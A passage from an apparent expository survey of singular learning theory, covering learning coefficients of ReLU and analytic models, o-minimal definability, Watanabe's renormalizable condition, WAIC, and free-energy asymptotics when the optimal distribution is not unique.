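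The theorem does not give the value of lambda. Loi and Pham (2021) prove a bound in *Bounds for volumes of sub-level sets of polynomials and applications* for any polynomial of degree D that is not identically zero. The part of a bounded set where the polynomial's absolute value is below e has volume at most a constant times e^(1/D). Suppose that the inputs take finitely many values and the network has L layers of weights. Its output is then piecewise polynomial of degree at most L in the parameters, and the squared loss has degree at most 2L. Under a uniform prior, applying the bound on each piece shows that either a positive volume of parameters is optimal and lambda is 0, or lambda is at least 1/(2L).

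### Cells and shifts in place of resolution

The proofs of these theorems use the preparation theorem of Lion and Rolin in place of Hironaka's resolution. Cluckers and colleagues describe it as a version of local resolution of singularities. One cuts parameter space into finitely many cells and shifts each coordinate by a function of the earlier ones. On each cell, K then equals a product of rational powers of the shifted coordinates, times a factor that stays between two positive constants. Cluckers and Miller (2013) state the corresponding result for constructible functions, where powers of logarithms also appear, in *Bounding the decay of oscillatory integrals with a constructible amplitude function*.

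A shift of this kind, such as replacing c by ab + c in Watanabe's three-parameter example, preserves volume. The difficulty is then the shape of the cells, which can have curved and cusped boundaries. A second substitution, called rectilinearization, straightens the cells into cubes.

The shared-hinge model of the previous section, where K was comparable to u^2 + v^2 + |t|^3, illustrates this. For simplicity, we drop v and take K = u^2 + t^3, with u and t uniform on [0, 1]. The curve u^2 = t^3 divides the unit square into two cells.

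Where u^2 is the larger term, t lies between 0 and u^(2/3), so put t = u^(2/3) s with s in [0, 1]. The cell becomes a square, and K = u^2 (1 + s^3). The volume element gains a factor u^(2/3). Just as in the formula (h+1)/(2k), the exponent is one plus the power in the volume element, divided by the power in K:

(2/3 + 1)/2 = 5/6.

Where t^3 is the larger term, substituting u = t^(3/2) s gives K = t^3 (1 + s^2), and the volume element gains a factor of t^(3/2). The exponent is then (3/2 + 1)/3, again 5/6, which agrees with the sum rule, 1/2 + 1/3.

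In general, lambda is the smallest such ratio over all cells and coordinates, and it is rational because all the powers are rational. The multiplicity is the largest number of coordinates on one cube that attain this minimum. As in the analytic case, the multiplicity is at most d.

### A hinge at the edge of the data

A single ReLU unit can have a learning coefficient of 1/3. Let the output be a max(0, x-b), with x uniform on [0, 1], and let the true function be zero. The parameters a and b are independent and uniform on [0, 1]. The mean of max(0, x-b)^2 is (1-b)^3/3, so

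K = a^2 (1-b)^3 / 6.

The optimal set consists of the edge a = 0, where the unit has no influence, and the edge b = 1, where it never switches on. To find the volume, write c = 1-b and E = 6e, with e below 1/6. If c is below E^(1/3), every value of a qualifies. For larger c, a must be below E^(1/2) c^(-3/2). Integrating over c gives

V(e) = E^(1/3) + 2 E^(1/2) (E^(-1/6) - 1) = 3 (6e)^(1/3) - 2 (6e)^(1/2).

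So lambda = 1/3 and m = 1. Near a typical point of the edge a = 0, the local coefficient is 1/2, but the edge b = 1 has the larger volume and determines lambda. The bounds of Loi and Pham come close here. K has degree 5, so lambda is at least 1/5. It vanishes to third order along a line, so lambda is at most 1/3. (They state the second bound for zeros inside the region, but a half-disc at the edge serves equally well.)

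K is a polynomial on the square, so this value does not require subanalytic geometry, and Lin treats analytic functions on regions defined by inequalities. The odd power is possible because the square has a boundary at b = 1. A polynomial with a factor (1-b)^3 changes sign there, and K is nonnegative, so the polynomial can equal K only for b ≤ 1. For b > 1 the unit is dead and K is zero. If the prior extended to b = 1.01, a positive volume of parameters would be optimal and lambda would drop from 1/3 to 0.

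The integral of exp(-nK) changes much less than lambda does. For the unit square it is close to

4.87 n^(-1/3) - 4.34 n^(-1/2),

which is about 0.044 at a million data points, for a penalty of 3.1. With b uniform on [0, 1.01], the dead strip adds 0.01 before normalization, and the penalty is 2.9. The two penalties separate clearly only when n is well above 100 million. A coefficient that a thin strip of dead parameters determines may therefore say little about realistic samples.

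### Why o-minimality alone is not enough

The first section's example K = exp(-1/w^2) is definable in an o-minimal structure that includes the exponential function on the whole real line. It has a single minimum and does not oscillate, yet V(e) is of order (log 1/e)^(-1/2) and the penalty grows only like (1/2) log log n.

The penalty can also grow faster than any multiple of log n. Take K = 1/log(1/|w|) on [-1/2, 1/2], again with K(0) = 0. Then V(e) = 2 exp(-1/e), and the penalty grows like 2 n^(1/2). A realizable ReLU regression with bounded inputs cannot produce this second example, since K then grows at most quadratically away from a true parameter. With Gaussian inputs, a realizable ReLU regression can produce losses like the first example, as the unit max(0, wx - 1) did.

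Polynomial boundedness fails in both examples. If a globally subanalytic function of one variable tends to zero but is not identically zero near the limit, it decays like a constant times some positive rational power.

Some definitions of the threshold give the same value for losses whose penalties grow differently. *On Higher-Order Geometric Refinements of Classical Covariance Asymptotics* (2026) defines the real log canonical threshold as the largest s (strictly, the supremum) for which K^(-s) is locally integrable against the prior density. This definition applies to any nonnegative K. For K = exp(-1/w^2) the threshold is 0, because exp(s/w^2) is not integrable near zero for any s > 0. The threshold is also 0 for a dead unit that fits the truth, although the penalty stays bounded there and grows without limit for exp(-1/w^2).

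Kaiser and Ruppert note that no general result covers integrals of functions definable in an arbitrary o-minimal structure. Even the integral of exp(-x^2) is not definable from restricted analytic functions and the exponential, although it is definable in a larger o-minimal structure.

### When averaging over inputs leaves the class

K is an integral over the inputs, so it may contain logarithms even if the loss at each input is semialgebraic. Logarithms do not appear for ReLU networks with uniform inputs on a box, but heavy-tailed inputs can produce them.

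Let the output be max(0, wx) - max(0, wx - 1), which for w in [0, 1] and positive x equals the smaller of wx and 1. Let the true function be zero, and let x have density 2/x^3 for x above 1. Splitting the average at x = 1/w gives

K = w^2 log(1/w) + w^2/2.

This K is constructible but not globally subanalytic. With w uniform on [0, 1], solving K = e to leading order yields

V(e) ~ (2e / log(1/e))^(1/2).

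The exponent is 1/2, but the logarithm has power -1/2, so the multiplicity would have to be 1/2. The penalty is (1/2) log n + (1/2) log log n. The log log n term increases the penalty here, whereas under the usual volume law it can only reduce it.

Another reason to treat Gaussian inputs separately is that their density is not globally subanalytic on an unbounded space. This doesn't matter when neither the network nor the truth has biases, because multiplying an input by a positive number r then multiplies both outputs by r. The length of a Gaussian input is independent of its direction, so K is a constant times the average squared error over the unit sphere, which is compact. This covers the Gaussian student-teacher loss, whose closed form is globally subanalytic.

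With biases, the difficulty comes from hinges that move far into the tail of the input distribution. For one input and a hinge at -b/w, the integrals involve the error function at that point. If -b/w stays bounded, they involve the error function only on a compact interval, where it is a restricted analytic function. If w goes to zero with b fixed, the hinge goes to infinity and terms like exp(-b^2/(2w^2)) appear.

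With two or more inputs, such terms can occur even if every hinge passes close to the origin. Two hinge lines at a small angle theta and a small offset beta cross at a distance of about beta/theta. Beyond the crossing, one unit is on where the other should be off, which contributes a term of order exp(-beta^2/(2 theta^2)), up to powers. K is therefore not globally subanalytic near the parameter where the lines coincide. The extra term may be too small to affect lambda, but one has to prove this for each model, for example by finding a subanalytic function comparable to K.

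### Finite sample complexity

Definability in any o-minimal structure does suffice for a different kind of learning guarantee. Kratsios and colleagues consider a fixed feedforward network whose layers are all definable in one such structure. For binary classification they prove that a sample of size

n ≥ C (A + log(1/delta)) / epsilon^2

is enough. With probability at least 1 - delta, the error rate on the sample is then within epsilon of the true error rate for all parameters at once. C is a universal constant and A depends only on the architecture. The weights can be unbounded and the data can have any distribution. A similar bound, with extra logarithms, holds for regression with a bounded definable loss.

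The reason is that a definable family of sets always has finite VC dimension, which classical theorems turn into a sample size. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of points that the family shatters, meaning that its members pick out every possible subset of the group. *On sample complexity of neural networks* (Usvyatsov, 2019) improved the dependence of the sample size on the number p of weights. The VC dimension can be of order p^2 even for common activations, but in an o-minimal structure the number of subsets that the family picks out from n points grows no faster than roughly n^p. The resulting sample size is of order (p/epsilon^2) log(2p/epsilon^2), plus a term for delta.

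These bounds don't determine lambda. They apply equally to max(0, wx) and max(0, wx - 1) under Gaussian inputs (with the loss clipped to make it bounded), although the first has lambda = 1/2 and the second has no positive learning coefficient. Solving for epsilon gives an error of order n^(-1/2), which is about 0.001 at a million data points if one ignores the constants, while the Bayesian generalization error lambda/n is 0.0000005 for lambda = 1/2. The uniform bound must hold for every parameter and every distribution, whereas lambda describes the prior volume close to the optimal set for one distribution.

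Kinn and Petersen (2026), in *Fast approximation and learning of binary classification tasks in o-minimal structures*, put the assumption on the truth instead. They use noiseless labels at uniformly distributed points to learn definable regions with uniform bounds on the number and smoothness of their boundary pieces. If the boundaries are s times differentiable in D dimensions, the expected misclassification error is of order n^(-s/(s+D-1)), up to an arbitrarily small power of n. For example, the rate is n^(-2/3) when s = D = 2. Their ReLU networks grow with n, so the result does not give a coefficient for any fixed network either.

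### The random stage

There appears to be no published proof of the full free energy theorem for globally subanalytic K. Nagayasu and Watanabe prove an upper bound for ReLU networks. Recent work still starts from analyticity. Levine states the volume law for real analytic K, and *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* verifies its main assumption only for analytic models, noting that ReLU models are not analytic.

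The obstacle is that Watanabe's argument requires one factorization of the log likelihood ratio f(x, w), as a monomial in w times a factor analytic in w, that works for all the data at once. Preparation gives cells on which K is a monomial, but the walls of f in parameter space depend on the input x. One cell of K can therefore contain the walls of many data points, and f need not factor this way there.

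A weaker statement would be enough to determine the coefficients of log n and log log n. Suppose that the truth is realizable. Let M_n be the largest value, over all parameters with K > 0, of |n K_n - nK| divided by (nK)^(1/2). Then

|n K_n - nK| ≤ M_n (nK)^(1/2) ≤ (nK + M_n^2)/2,

so n K_n lies between nK/2 - M_n^2/2 and 3nK/2 + M_n^2/2. If M_n stays bounded in probability, the volume law gives a penalty of lambda log n - (m-1) log log n plus a bounded random amount.

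If K is definable together with the network, the functions f/K^(1/2) form a definable family, so the regions under their graphs have finite VC dimension. A standard theorem on empirical processes then implies that M_n is bounded in probability, provided that the largest value of |f|/K^(1/2) over all parameters, taken separately at each data point, has a finite mean square. For the unit max(0, wx) with x uniform on [-1, 1], the factor |w| cancels from the ratio and the condition holds. This agrees with the direct calculation in the section on one ReLU unit.

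The condition fails in the example with lambda = 1/3. There the output divided by K^(1/2) is

6^(1/2) (x-b) / (1-b)^(3/2)

for x above b. For x above 2/3, its largest value over b is about 0.94 (1-x)^(-1/2), and the mean of the square diverges, though only logarithmically. The same thing happens when two units share a hinge, because the tent-shaped error is concentrated on a shrinking interval of inputs. So the general argument breaks down in models where the kink or the edge of the data produces an exponent of 1/3.

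In the example with lambda = 1/3, the penalty is (1/3) log n plus a bounded random amount, even though M_n is unbounded. The noise is a different weighted sum at each distance c = 1-b from the edge. There are about log n separate scales of c, and M_n is unbounded because the largest of these normalized sums grows like (2 log log n)^(1/2). But most of the integral comes from c of order n^(-1/3), where about n^(2/3) data points contribute and the noise is of order 1. At a distance 2^j times larger, the contribution without noise falls by a factor of about 2^(j/2). With high probability, the noise raises it by only a power of j for all j at once, so the sum over scales stays bounded.

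## An unrealizable truth with one best distribution

If the truth is unrealizable, the noise can dominate K even in an analytic model with one parameter. The deterministic stage is unchanged, because an analytic K obeys the volume law whether or not the truth is realizable. But the log likelihood ratio f may fluctuate far more than its mean, K, would suggest.

From here on, we assume that all optimal parameters give the same distribution p0, the model's best approximation to the truth q. *From Global to Local* (2025) lists this uniqueness separately from the variance bound, E[f] ≥ C E[f^2]. The bound implies uniqueness, as noted in the first section, but Watanabe gives an example where uniqueness holds and the bound fails.

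### The renormalizable condition

In his 2010 paper on learning curves, Watanabe asks which unrealizable truths still obey the usual laws. Let D(w) be the Kullback-Leibler divergence from p0, not from q, to the model at w. He calls the pair of truth and model renormalizable if there are constants A > 0 and epsilon > 0 such that

K(w) ≥ A D(w) whenever D(w) ≤ epsilon.

D measures how far the distribution at w is from the best one, and K measures how much worse it predicts. The condition therefore excludes parameters near W0 whose distributions differ from p0 but have almost the same loss.

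If the truth is realizable, p0 = q and K = D, so A = 1 works. If the model is regular for the truth, then near the single optimal parameter D is at most a quadratic form and K is at least a positive definite quadratic form, so some A works. If the model is singular and the truth is unrealizable, the condition may hold or fail.

Regression makes the difference between K and D explicit. Let the network compute g_w(x) with noise of variance 1, let g0 be the best function it can compute, and let r(x) be the true mean of y. Then

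D(w) = (1/2) E[(g_w - g0)^2],

K(w) = D(w) + E[(g0 - r)(g_w - g0)].

The second term of K is zero if g0 = r. If the functions g_w form a convex set, as they do when only the output weights vary, the term cannot be negative, because if it were, a small step from g0 towards g_w would lower the loss. When the hidden weights can vary, the set is generally not convex, so the second term can be negative and cancel nearly all of D.

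### Where the proof divides by u^k

The random stage of the free energy theorem needs f to contain the factor u^k, the square root of K in the resolved coordinates. The renormalizable condition provides it in two steps. First, D is the mean under p0 of f + exp(-f) - 1, because the mean of exp(-f) under p0 is the total probability of the model's density, which is 1. For t near 0, t + exp(-t) - 1 is at least a constant B times t^2. The condition therefore gives

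K(w) ≥ A B × (the mean of f^2 under p0).

Now take a chart with one coordinate, where K = u^(2k), and expand f as c_1(x) u + c_2(x) u^2 + ... If the first nonzero coefficient were c_j with j < k, the mean of f^2 would be of order u^(2j). This is much larger than u^(2k) when u is small, so it would violate the inequality. All coefficients below c_k must therefore vanish, and f = u^k a(x, u) with an analytic a. (The inequality for t holds only for bounded t, but f tends to zero with u at each x, which is enough to identify the first coefficient.)

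This inequality involves the mean of f^2 under p0, whereas relatively finite variance involves its mean under q. The division lets us bound the mean under q. If p0 is positive wherever q is, coefficients that vanish under p0 also vanish under q. The mean of f^2 under q is then u^(2k) times the mean of a^2 under q. If the mean of a^2 is bounded, this product is at most a constant times K.

If f is not divisible by u^k, then f/u^k is infinite on W0 for some data. The empirical process xi_n(u), which averages this quotient over the sample, then does not exist there, so the proof cannot continue.

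### The laws with lambda and nu

If the model is analytic and the condition holds, the rest of the proof is the same as for a realizable truth, so the free energy formula and the laws for prediction keep the form given in the first section. The singular fluctuation nu in those laws is defined using what Watanabe calls the functional variance, which is the posterior variance of log p(X_i|w) summed over the data points. The expectation of the functional variance converges to 2 nu.

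The constant enters through the posterior mean of nK. Integration by parts shows that this mean is lambda plus half the posterior mean of (nK)^(1/2) xi, where xi is the noise. A second integration by parts, over the Gaussian process, shows that the second term has expectation nu. A Gibbs prediction, which uses one parameter drawn at random from the posterior, therefore has expected loss L(w0) + (lambda + nu)/n. The Bayesian prediction averages the densities over the posterior, which lowers the expected loss by nu/n to L(w0) + lambda/n.

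In a regular model with d parameters, nu is half the trace of I J^(-1). J is the Hessian of K at w0, and I is the covariance matrix of the gradient of log p(X|w0). If the truth is also realizable, I = J and nu = d/2. When Watanabe wrote the paper, he knew lambda for several singular models, but not nu.

### A model that breaks the laws

Let the truth be the standard normal distribution in the plane. The model is a normal distribution with the same covariance and mean

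(a, (a^4 - a^2 + 1)^(1/2)),

with one parameter a. Give a uniform prior on [-1, 1]. The squared distance from the origin to the mean is a^2 + a^4 - a^2 + 1 = 1 + a^4. The divergence from the truth is half of this, so the only optimal parameter is a = 0, and

K = a^4/2.

This K is a polynomial and V(e) = (2e)^(1/4), so lambda = 1/4 and m = 1. The integral of exp(-nK) gives a penalty of (1/4) log n, which is consistent with these values.

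Write h(a) for the second coordinate of the mean minus 1, which is close to -a^2/2. The divergence from p0 is D = a^4/2 - h(a), or about a^2/2. The ratio K/D is therefore about a^2, which goes to zero, so no constant A works. The log likelihood ratio at a data point (x, y) is

f = a^4/2 - a x - h(a) y.

The mean of f is a^4/2, but its mean square is about a^2. The proof requires f to be divisible by a^2, but f contains the term a x, which is divisible only by a.

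Let xi_1 and xi_2 be n^(-1/2) times the sums of the x's and of the y's, which are independent standard normal variables. Then

n K_n(a) = n a^4/2 - n^(1/2) a xi_1 - n^(1/2) h(a) xi_2.

The first two terms balance when a is of order n^(-1/6), and both are then of order n^(1/3). Under the usual conditions, signal and noise balance at order 1. The xi_2 term is only of order n^(1/6), so to leading order the minimum lies at

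a* = (xi_1/2)^(1/3) n^(-1/6),

where n K_n equals -(3/2) (|xi_1|/2)^(4/3) n^(1/3). The second derivative at a* is about 6n a*^2, which is of order n^(2/3). The posterior is therefore close to a normal distribution of width n^(-1/3), centred much further than that from the best parameter. At a million data points, a* is typically around 0.08 from zero, on a side that depends on the sign of xi_1, and the posterior's standard deviation is about 0.005.

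The free energy is

F_n = n L_n(w0) - (3/2) (|xi_1|/2)^(4/3) n^(1/3) + O_p(n^(1/6)).

At a million data points the new term averages about -49, compared with 3.5 for (1/4) log n, so it lowers the free energy. Any term that changes the leading order must lower it, because the mean of F_n is still at most n L(w0) + (1/4) log n plus a constant. This upper bound follows from Jensen's inequality, which does not use the variance condition, but the lower bound fails.

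### The constants

The Gibbs loss exceeds L(w0) by about K(a*), which is (1/2) (|xi_1|/2)^(4/3) n^(-2/3). The mean of |xi_1|^(4/3) is 2^(2/3) Gamma(7/6)/pi^(1/2), or about 0.831, so the mean excess is about (1/2) 2^(-4/3) (0.831) n^(-2/3), or 0.165 n^(-2/3).

Watanabe writes his results in terms of a constant Q, printed as 0.831. This value appears to lack the factor 2^(-4/3), so his constants are too large by a factor of about 2.5. The exponent -2/3 is correct. The last column below gives the values from his formulas with Q = 0.330, and the other column gives what the laws predict when the condition holds.

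| Mean excess over L(w0) | With the condition, times 1/n | In the example, times n^(-2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Gibbs loss, new data | lambda + nu | 0.165 |
| Gibbs loss, training data | lambda - nu | -0.495 |
| Bayes loss, new data | lambda | -0.165 |
| Bayes loss, training data | lambda - 2 nu | -0.824 |
| Functional variance divided by n (not an excess) | 2 nu | 0.659 |

The Bayes loss on new data is below L(w0), so the averaged prediction beats the best single distribution in the model. This is possible because the average of several normal distributions is not in the model. The means lie on an arc around the truth, and averaging over part of the arc moves the prediction inside the arc. The free energy confirms the value, because its -0.495 n^(1/3) term changes by -0.165 n^(-2/3) per data point.

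### How special the example is

The failure comes from the position of the truth, which is at the origin, the centre of the unit circle. Near a = 0 the means follow that circle so closely that their distance from the origin changes only at fourth order. Kinks are not the cause, because every function in the example is analytic.

If the truth moves to (0, c) with c between 0 and 1, then K = a^4/2 - c h(a), which is close to c a^2/2 for small a. The model is regular for this truth, the condition holds, and lambda = 1/2. Since I = 1 and J = c, nu is 1/(2c). For c = 0.01, nu is 50, and the quadratic term dominates only once n is well above c^(-3), or a million. If c is slightly negative, a = 0 is no longer optimal, and two different distributions are equally good. In this family, the failure therefore requires c to be exactly 0, but a value near 0 can have much the same effect at realistic sample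 sizes.

Flatter minima make the convergence slower. Replacing a^4 by a^6 under the square root gives K = a^6/2 and lambda = 1/6. The same balance of signal and noise then puts the posterior at distance n^(-1/10), and losses approach their limit at rate n^(-3/5). A smaller lambda means faster learning in realizable problems, but slower learning here.

Estimates of lambda also fail in the example. Watanabe's 2012 paper proves that, if the condition holds, lambda can be recovered from a tempered posterior, which raises the likelihood to a small power beta, such as 1/log n. The mean of n K_n under this posterior, multiplied by beta, converges to lambda. In the example, this product is about 1/2 - (3/2) beta (|xi_1|/2)^(4/3) n^(1/3). With beta = 1/log n and a million data points, it averages roughly -3 instead of 1/4. Tempering suppresses the noise only if beta is much smaller than n^(-1/3).

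### A kink that helps

In a ReLU network, an unrealizable truth can make the noise easier to control. In the earlier model, two units with outgoing weights a1 and a2 share a hinge at b0. Suppose their combined output g0 = max(0, x - b0) is now the best local approximation to a continuous function r outside the model, and that g0 exceeds r by rho > 0 at the hinge.

Separating the hinges by t adds a tent-shaped function with area a1 a2 t^2/2 to the output. By the regression formula, K gains a term of about rho a1 a2 t^2/2. For a realizable truth this term is absent, and the leading term is the cubic one. If K is also quadratic in the errors of the merged unit, the local learning coefficient is 3/2 instead of 4/3. (If rho is negative, separating the hinges lowers the loss, and the parameter is not a minimum.)

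The tent contributes only order |t|^3 to the mean of f^2, which is small compared with K, so the variance condition holds. The noise can also be controlled uniformly, because K^(1/2) is now of order |t|, like the height of the tent, and so the tent divided by K^(1/2) stays bounded. In the realizable case this ratio had no square-integrable bound, so the control failed. If r is piecewise polynomial, the VC dimension argument from the previous section gives a local penalty of (3/2) log n plus a bounded random amount.

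### WAIC without the condition

The widely applicable information criterion (WAIC) estimates the Bayes loss on new data from the training data alone. It is the Bayes training loss plus the functional variance divided by n. Both right-hand columns of the table agree with this formula, since lambda - 2 nu + 2 nu = lambda and -0.824 + 0.659 = -0.165.

Watanabe's derivation shows why the criterion can survive. For a new data point X, let T_n(alpha) be the expectation of minus the logarithm of the integral of

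exp(-alpha f(X, w) - n K_n(w))

against the prior. The Bayes loss at X exceeds L(w0) by T_n(1) - T_n(0) on average. A training point already appears once in the posterior, so its excess loss is T_(n-1)(2) - T_(n-1)(1). The mean posterior variance of log p(X|w) is minus the second derivative of T_n. If T_n is nearly quadratic between 0 and 2 and hardly changes when n grows by 1, the difference between the two losses equals that variance. Watanabe calls the resulting relations the equations of states. They mention neither lambda nor resolution of singularities.

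In the example, he finds that the equations hold with an error smaller than n^(-2/3), although the functional variance grows like n^(1/3) instead of converging. He thinks this suggests a more general law, which he leaves open. For regular models with an unrealizable truth, Watanabe (2010) proves the equations in *Equations of States in Statistical Learning for an Unrealizable and Regular Case* and shows that they are asymptotically equivalent to the Takeuchi criterion, a classical correction for misspecified models. He concludes in the abstract that the equations apply whatever the truth is, but the proofs don't cover singular models with an unrealizable truth that fails the renormalizable condition.

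Leave-one-out cross-validation predicts each data point from the others. Its expected value is exactly the expected loss after n - 1 data points, for any truth and any model, so the question doesn't arise. Watanabe writes in his 2024 review that cross-validation differs from WAIC by less than order 1/n under the usual conditions, but that its standard numerical approximation can be unstable if single data points have a large influence.

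### Local minima and changing data in reinforcement learning

Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extend the free energy formula to agents that learn by acting. The loss G(w) is the regret, which is the best possible expected return minus the expected return of the policy with parameters w. The data are trajectories, or complete episodes. They are independent but not identically distributed, because the policy that collects them may change during training.

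To estimate the regret at w from a trajectory that another policy w' produced, one weights the trajectory's shortfall in return by the ratio of its probabilities under w and w'. The variance condition at a local minimum w0 concerns how this weighted shortfall changes between w0 and w. Its mean square change must be at most

C (G(w) - G(w0))

for all w near w0, with one constant C for all the policies w' that collected data. This form of the condition differs from Watanabe's in applying to local minima and in covering changing data. It serves the same purpose, because it again allows the division by u^k. A central limit theorem for non-identical variables then handles the noise.

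The condition often holds automatically at a global minimum. In a deterministic environment, no trajectory can do better than the optimal policy from the same starting state, so the weighted shortfalls are never negative. If the model contains an optimal policy, they are zero at the global minimum. A nonnegative variable bounded by M has a mean square of at most M times its mean, so the condition holds with C = M. This argument doesn't work for log likelihood ratios because they can be positive or negative.

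It also fails at local minima that are not global, where the weighted shortfall can go up or down. Elliott and colleagues note that one must then verify the condition if the minimum is degenerate. A problem with a single decision shows that it can fail. Let three actions have shortfalls 0, 1 and 2, and suppose that near a = 0 the policy chooses them with probabilities

1/4 + a, 1/2 - 2a - a^4, and 1/4 + a + a^4.

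The regret is 1 + a^4, so it has a local minimum at a = 0, but the model may contain the optimal policy elsewhere. If the data come from the policy at a = 0, the mean square change is about 24 a^2, so no constant multiple of a^4 can bound it near zero.

The noise then lowers the local free energy by an amount of order n^(1/3), as in Watanabe's example. Elliott and colleagues use the first section's trade-off between loss and learning coefficient, with regret as the loss, to predict when the posterior moves from one local minimum to another. At a minimum where the noise has this effect, the n^(1/3) term outweighs the log n term, so the posterior can stay there longer than predicted from the learning coefficients.

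## An unrealizable truth with two equally good distributions

The renormalizable condition in the previous section assumes a single best distribution, but a truth outside the model can have two. In the circle example, moving the truth slightly below the centre makes two normal distributions equally good, one on each side. *Asymptotic Behavior of Free Energy When Optimal Probability Distribution Is Not Unique* (Nagayasu and Watanabe, 2020) shows that the mean free energy then contains a new term, -mu n^(1/2), which is larger in magnitude than lambda log n when n is large enough.

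### Why the variance condition fails

Relatively finite variance forces all optimal parameters to give the same distribution. Nagayasu calls a model with this property essentially unique. If f is the log likelihood ratio log p(x|w1) - log p(x|w2) of two optimal parameters, then E[f] = L(w2) - L(w1) = 0, so E[f] ≥ c E[f^2] with c > 0 can hold only if f is zero for almost all data. Levine describes the condition as "a mild variance bound", which is fair for realizable truths and regular models, but it fails whenever two different distributions are both optimal.

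Learning theory has a closely related condition, the Bernstein condition, which bounds the variance of a predictor's excess loss by a multiple of its mean. *A Researcher's Guide to Empirical Risk Minimization* (2026) shows that in simple cases this condition improves the bound on the excess loss from order n^(-1/2) to order 1/n.

### Where the square root comes from

Suppose there are finitely many optimal distributions, and let w_i be a parameter that gives the i-th. We divide the parameter set into regions, one around the optimal parameters for each distribution. Nagayasu and Watanabe assume that the variance condition holds within each region, relative to that region's optimal distribution. The derivation has four steps.

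1. In region i, factor exp(-n L_n(w_i)) out of the marginal likelihood. The usual theorem applies to the integral that remains, which is n^(-lambda_i) (log n)^(m_i-1) times a random factor of order 1.

2. The marginal likelihood is the sum over regions, and the largest term determines its logarithm. Up to a bounded random amount, F_n is therefore the minimum over i of

n L_n(w_i) + lambda_i log n - (m_i-1) log log n.

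3. Each L_n(w_i) is an average of n independent terms with the same mean, L(w0). Write n L_n(w_i) = n L(w0) - n^(1/2) G_i. By the central limit theorem, the G_i converge to jointly normal variables with mean zero, and the covariance of G_i and G_j is that of log p(X|w_i) and log p(X|w_j). The regions thus differ by order n^(1/2), far more than their lambda_i log n terms do, and nearly all of the posterior ends up in the region with the largest G_i.

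4. Let mu be the mean of the largest G_i. It is positive, because the largest is never below G_1, which has mean zero, and is sometimes above it. Averaging over samples gives

E[F_n] = n L(w0) - mu n^(1/2) + lambda' log n - (m'-1) log log n + O(1),

where lambda' and m' are the averages of the lambda_i and m_i, weighted by the probability that each G_i is the largest.

With a single best distribution, n L_n(w0) also fluctuates by order n^(1/2), but the fluctuation averages to zero.

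For two optima, the larger of G_1 and G_2 is G_2 + max(0, G_1 - G_2). The difference G_1 - G_2 is normal, and its variance sigma^2 is the variance of f. Therefore

mu = sigma/(2 pi)^(1/2), or about 0.4 sigma.

A ReLU unit gives a simple example. Let x be uniform on [-1, 1], let y have mean |x| and variance 1, and let the output be max(0, wx). With w = 1, the unit matches the mean for positive inputs and outputs zero for negative ones. With w = -1, the reverse holds. Both values are optimal, and K = (|w|-1)^2/12. Small changes in w around 1 or -1 don't change which inputs activate the unit, so the kink at w = 0 doesn't affect lambda, which is 1/2 at each optimum. Here f = x(y - |x|/2), which has variance 23/60, so mu is about 0.25. At a million data points, the new term is -247, while lambda log n is 6.9.

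### The trapezoid experiment

Nagayasu and Watanabe test the expansion on a single sigmoid unit. The input x is uniform on [-2, 2]. The true mean of y rises linearly from 0 to 1 between x = -2 and x = -1, stays at 1 until x = 1, and falls linearly back to 0 at x = 2. The unit outputs 1/(1 + exp(-(ax+b))), which either rises or falls throughout, so it can follow only one side of this trapezoid. At (a, b) = (5.13, 7.71) it follows the left side closely and stays near 1 on the right, while at (-5.13, 7.71) it follows the right side and stays near 1 on the left. The two losses are equal by symmetry. The model is regular near each optimum, with lambda = 1 and m = 1.

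The simulation uses noise with a standard deviation of 0.2, for which numerical integration gives sigma = 4.44 and mu = 1.77. Apart from an unknown constant, E[F_n] - n L(w0) should fall from -13.1 at n = 100 to -37.0 at n = 600. Without the new term, it would rise from 4.6 to 6.4.

Nagayasu and Watanabe computed F_n on an evenly spaced grid of parameters, which avoids the sampling errors that affected their experiment on convolutional networks. They averaged over 10,000 simulated data sets at n = 100, and over 10,000 more at each further step of 100, up to 60,000 at n = 600, because the variance of F_n grows with n. The averages followed the predicted curve, and the remaining difference stayed at about the same size throughout, as the O(1) term should. This is good evidence for the square root, although it comes from one small model. (The printed prior for a is uniform on [0, 20], which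 would exclude the second optimum and with it the square-root term. The actual range was presumably [-20, 20].)

### What happens to predictions

If the expected loss on new data has an asymptotic expansion, the growth of E[F_n] from n to n + 1 shows that it is

L(w0) - mu/(2 n^(1/2)) + o(n^(-1/2)).

The expected loss is thus below that of the best single distribution and eventually rises as data accumulate. Nagayasu explains this by saying that the sample moves the posterior to the optimum nearest to the data. That explains the low training loss but not the low loss on new data, where all the optima do equally well on average.

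The gain comes from averaging, as a model with just two distributions, p1 and p2, makes clear. Give each prior probability 1/2, and let S be the sum of f over the sample, so that the posterior odds are exp(S). If S is far from zero, the prediction is almost exactly p1 or p2, and its expected loss is L(w0). If S is moderate, the prediction is a mixture of the two, which has a lower expected loss than either because the logarithm is concave. For a given S the gain is

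E[log(1 + exp(S+f))] - log(1 + exp(S)),

where f refers to a new data point. The integral of this gain over all S is sigma^2/2. Since S has variance n sigma^2, its density near zero is about 1/(sigma (2 pi n)^(1/2)). The product is mu/(2 n^(1/2)), the whole of the predicted gain.

So the gain is of order 1 in a fraction of samples proportional to n^(-1/2), and practically zero in the rest. In the trapezoid experiment at n = 600, the less favoured optimum has more than 1 percent of the posterior mass in only about 3 percent of samples.

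Nagayasu leaves open whether WAIC is valid here. In the two-distribution model, the same calculation shows that it is correct on average to order n^(-1/2). The mean training loss is L(w0) - 3 mu/(2 n^(1/2)), the functional variance divided by n averages mu/n^(1/2), and their sum is the expected loss on new data to this order. WAIC can still be inaccurate for a single sample, because the correction is usually close to zero and occasionally large.

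In his thesis, Nagayasu also looked for the rising loss directly. The truth is an equal mixture of four normal distributions centred at (1, 1), (1, -1), (-1, 1) and (-1, -1), and the model has only two components. Rotating the plane by 90 degrees leaves the truth unchanged but turns an optimal mixture into a different optimal mixture. Over 100 repetitions, the average loss was 2.569 at n = 100 and 2.586 at n = 500, each with a standard error of about 0.011. The increase is little more than one standard error of the difference. The printed values also cannot be log losses for the printed truth, because no prediction can have an expected loss below the truth's entropy, which exceeds the 2.84 of a single component.

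Nagayasu compares the rising loss to double descent, in which a neural network's test error can increase with more training data, but calls the relation unclear. The mechanism above requires averaging over the posterior. An ordinarily trained network predicts with one parameter vector, so a tie does not lower its expected loss in this way.

### Comparing models

For a single sample, step 2 gives

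F_n = n L_n(w_I) + lambda_I log n - (m_I-1) log log n + O_p(1),

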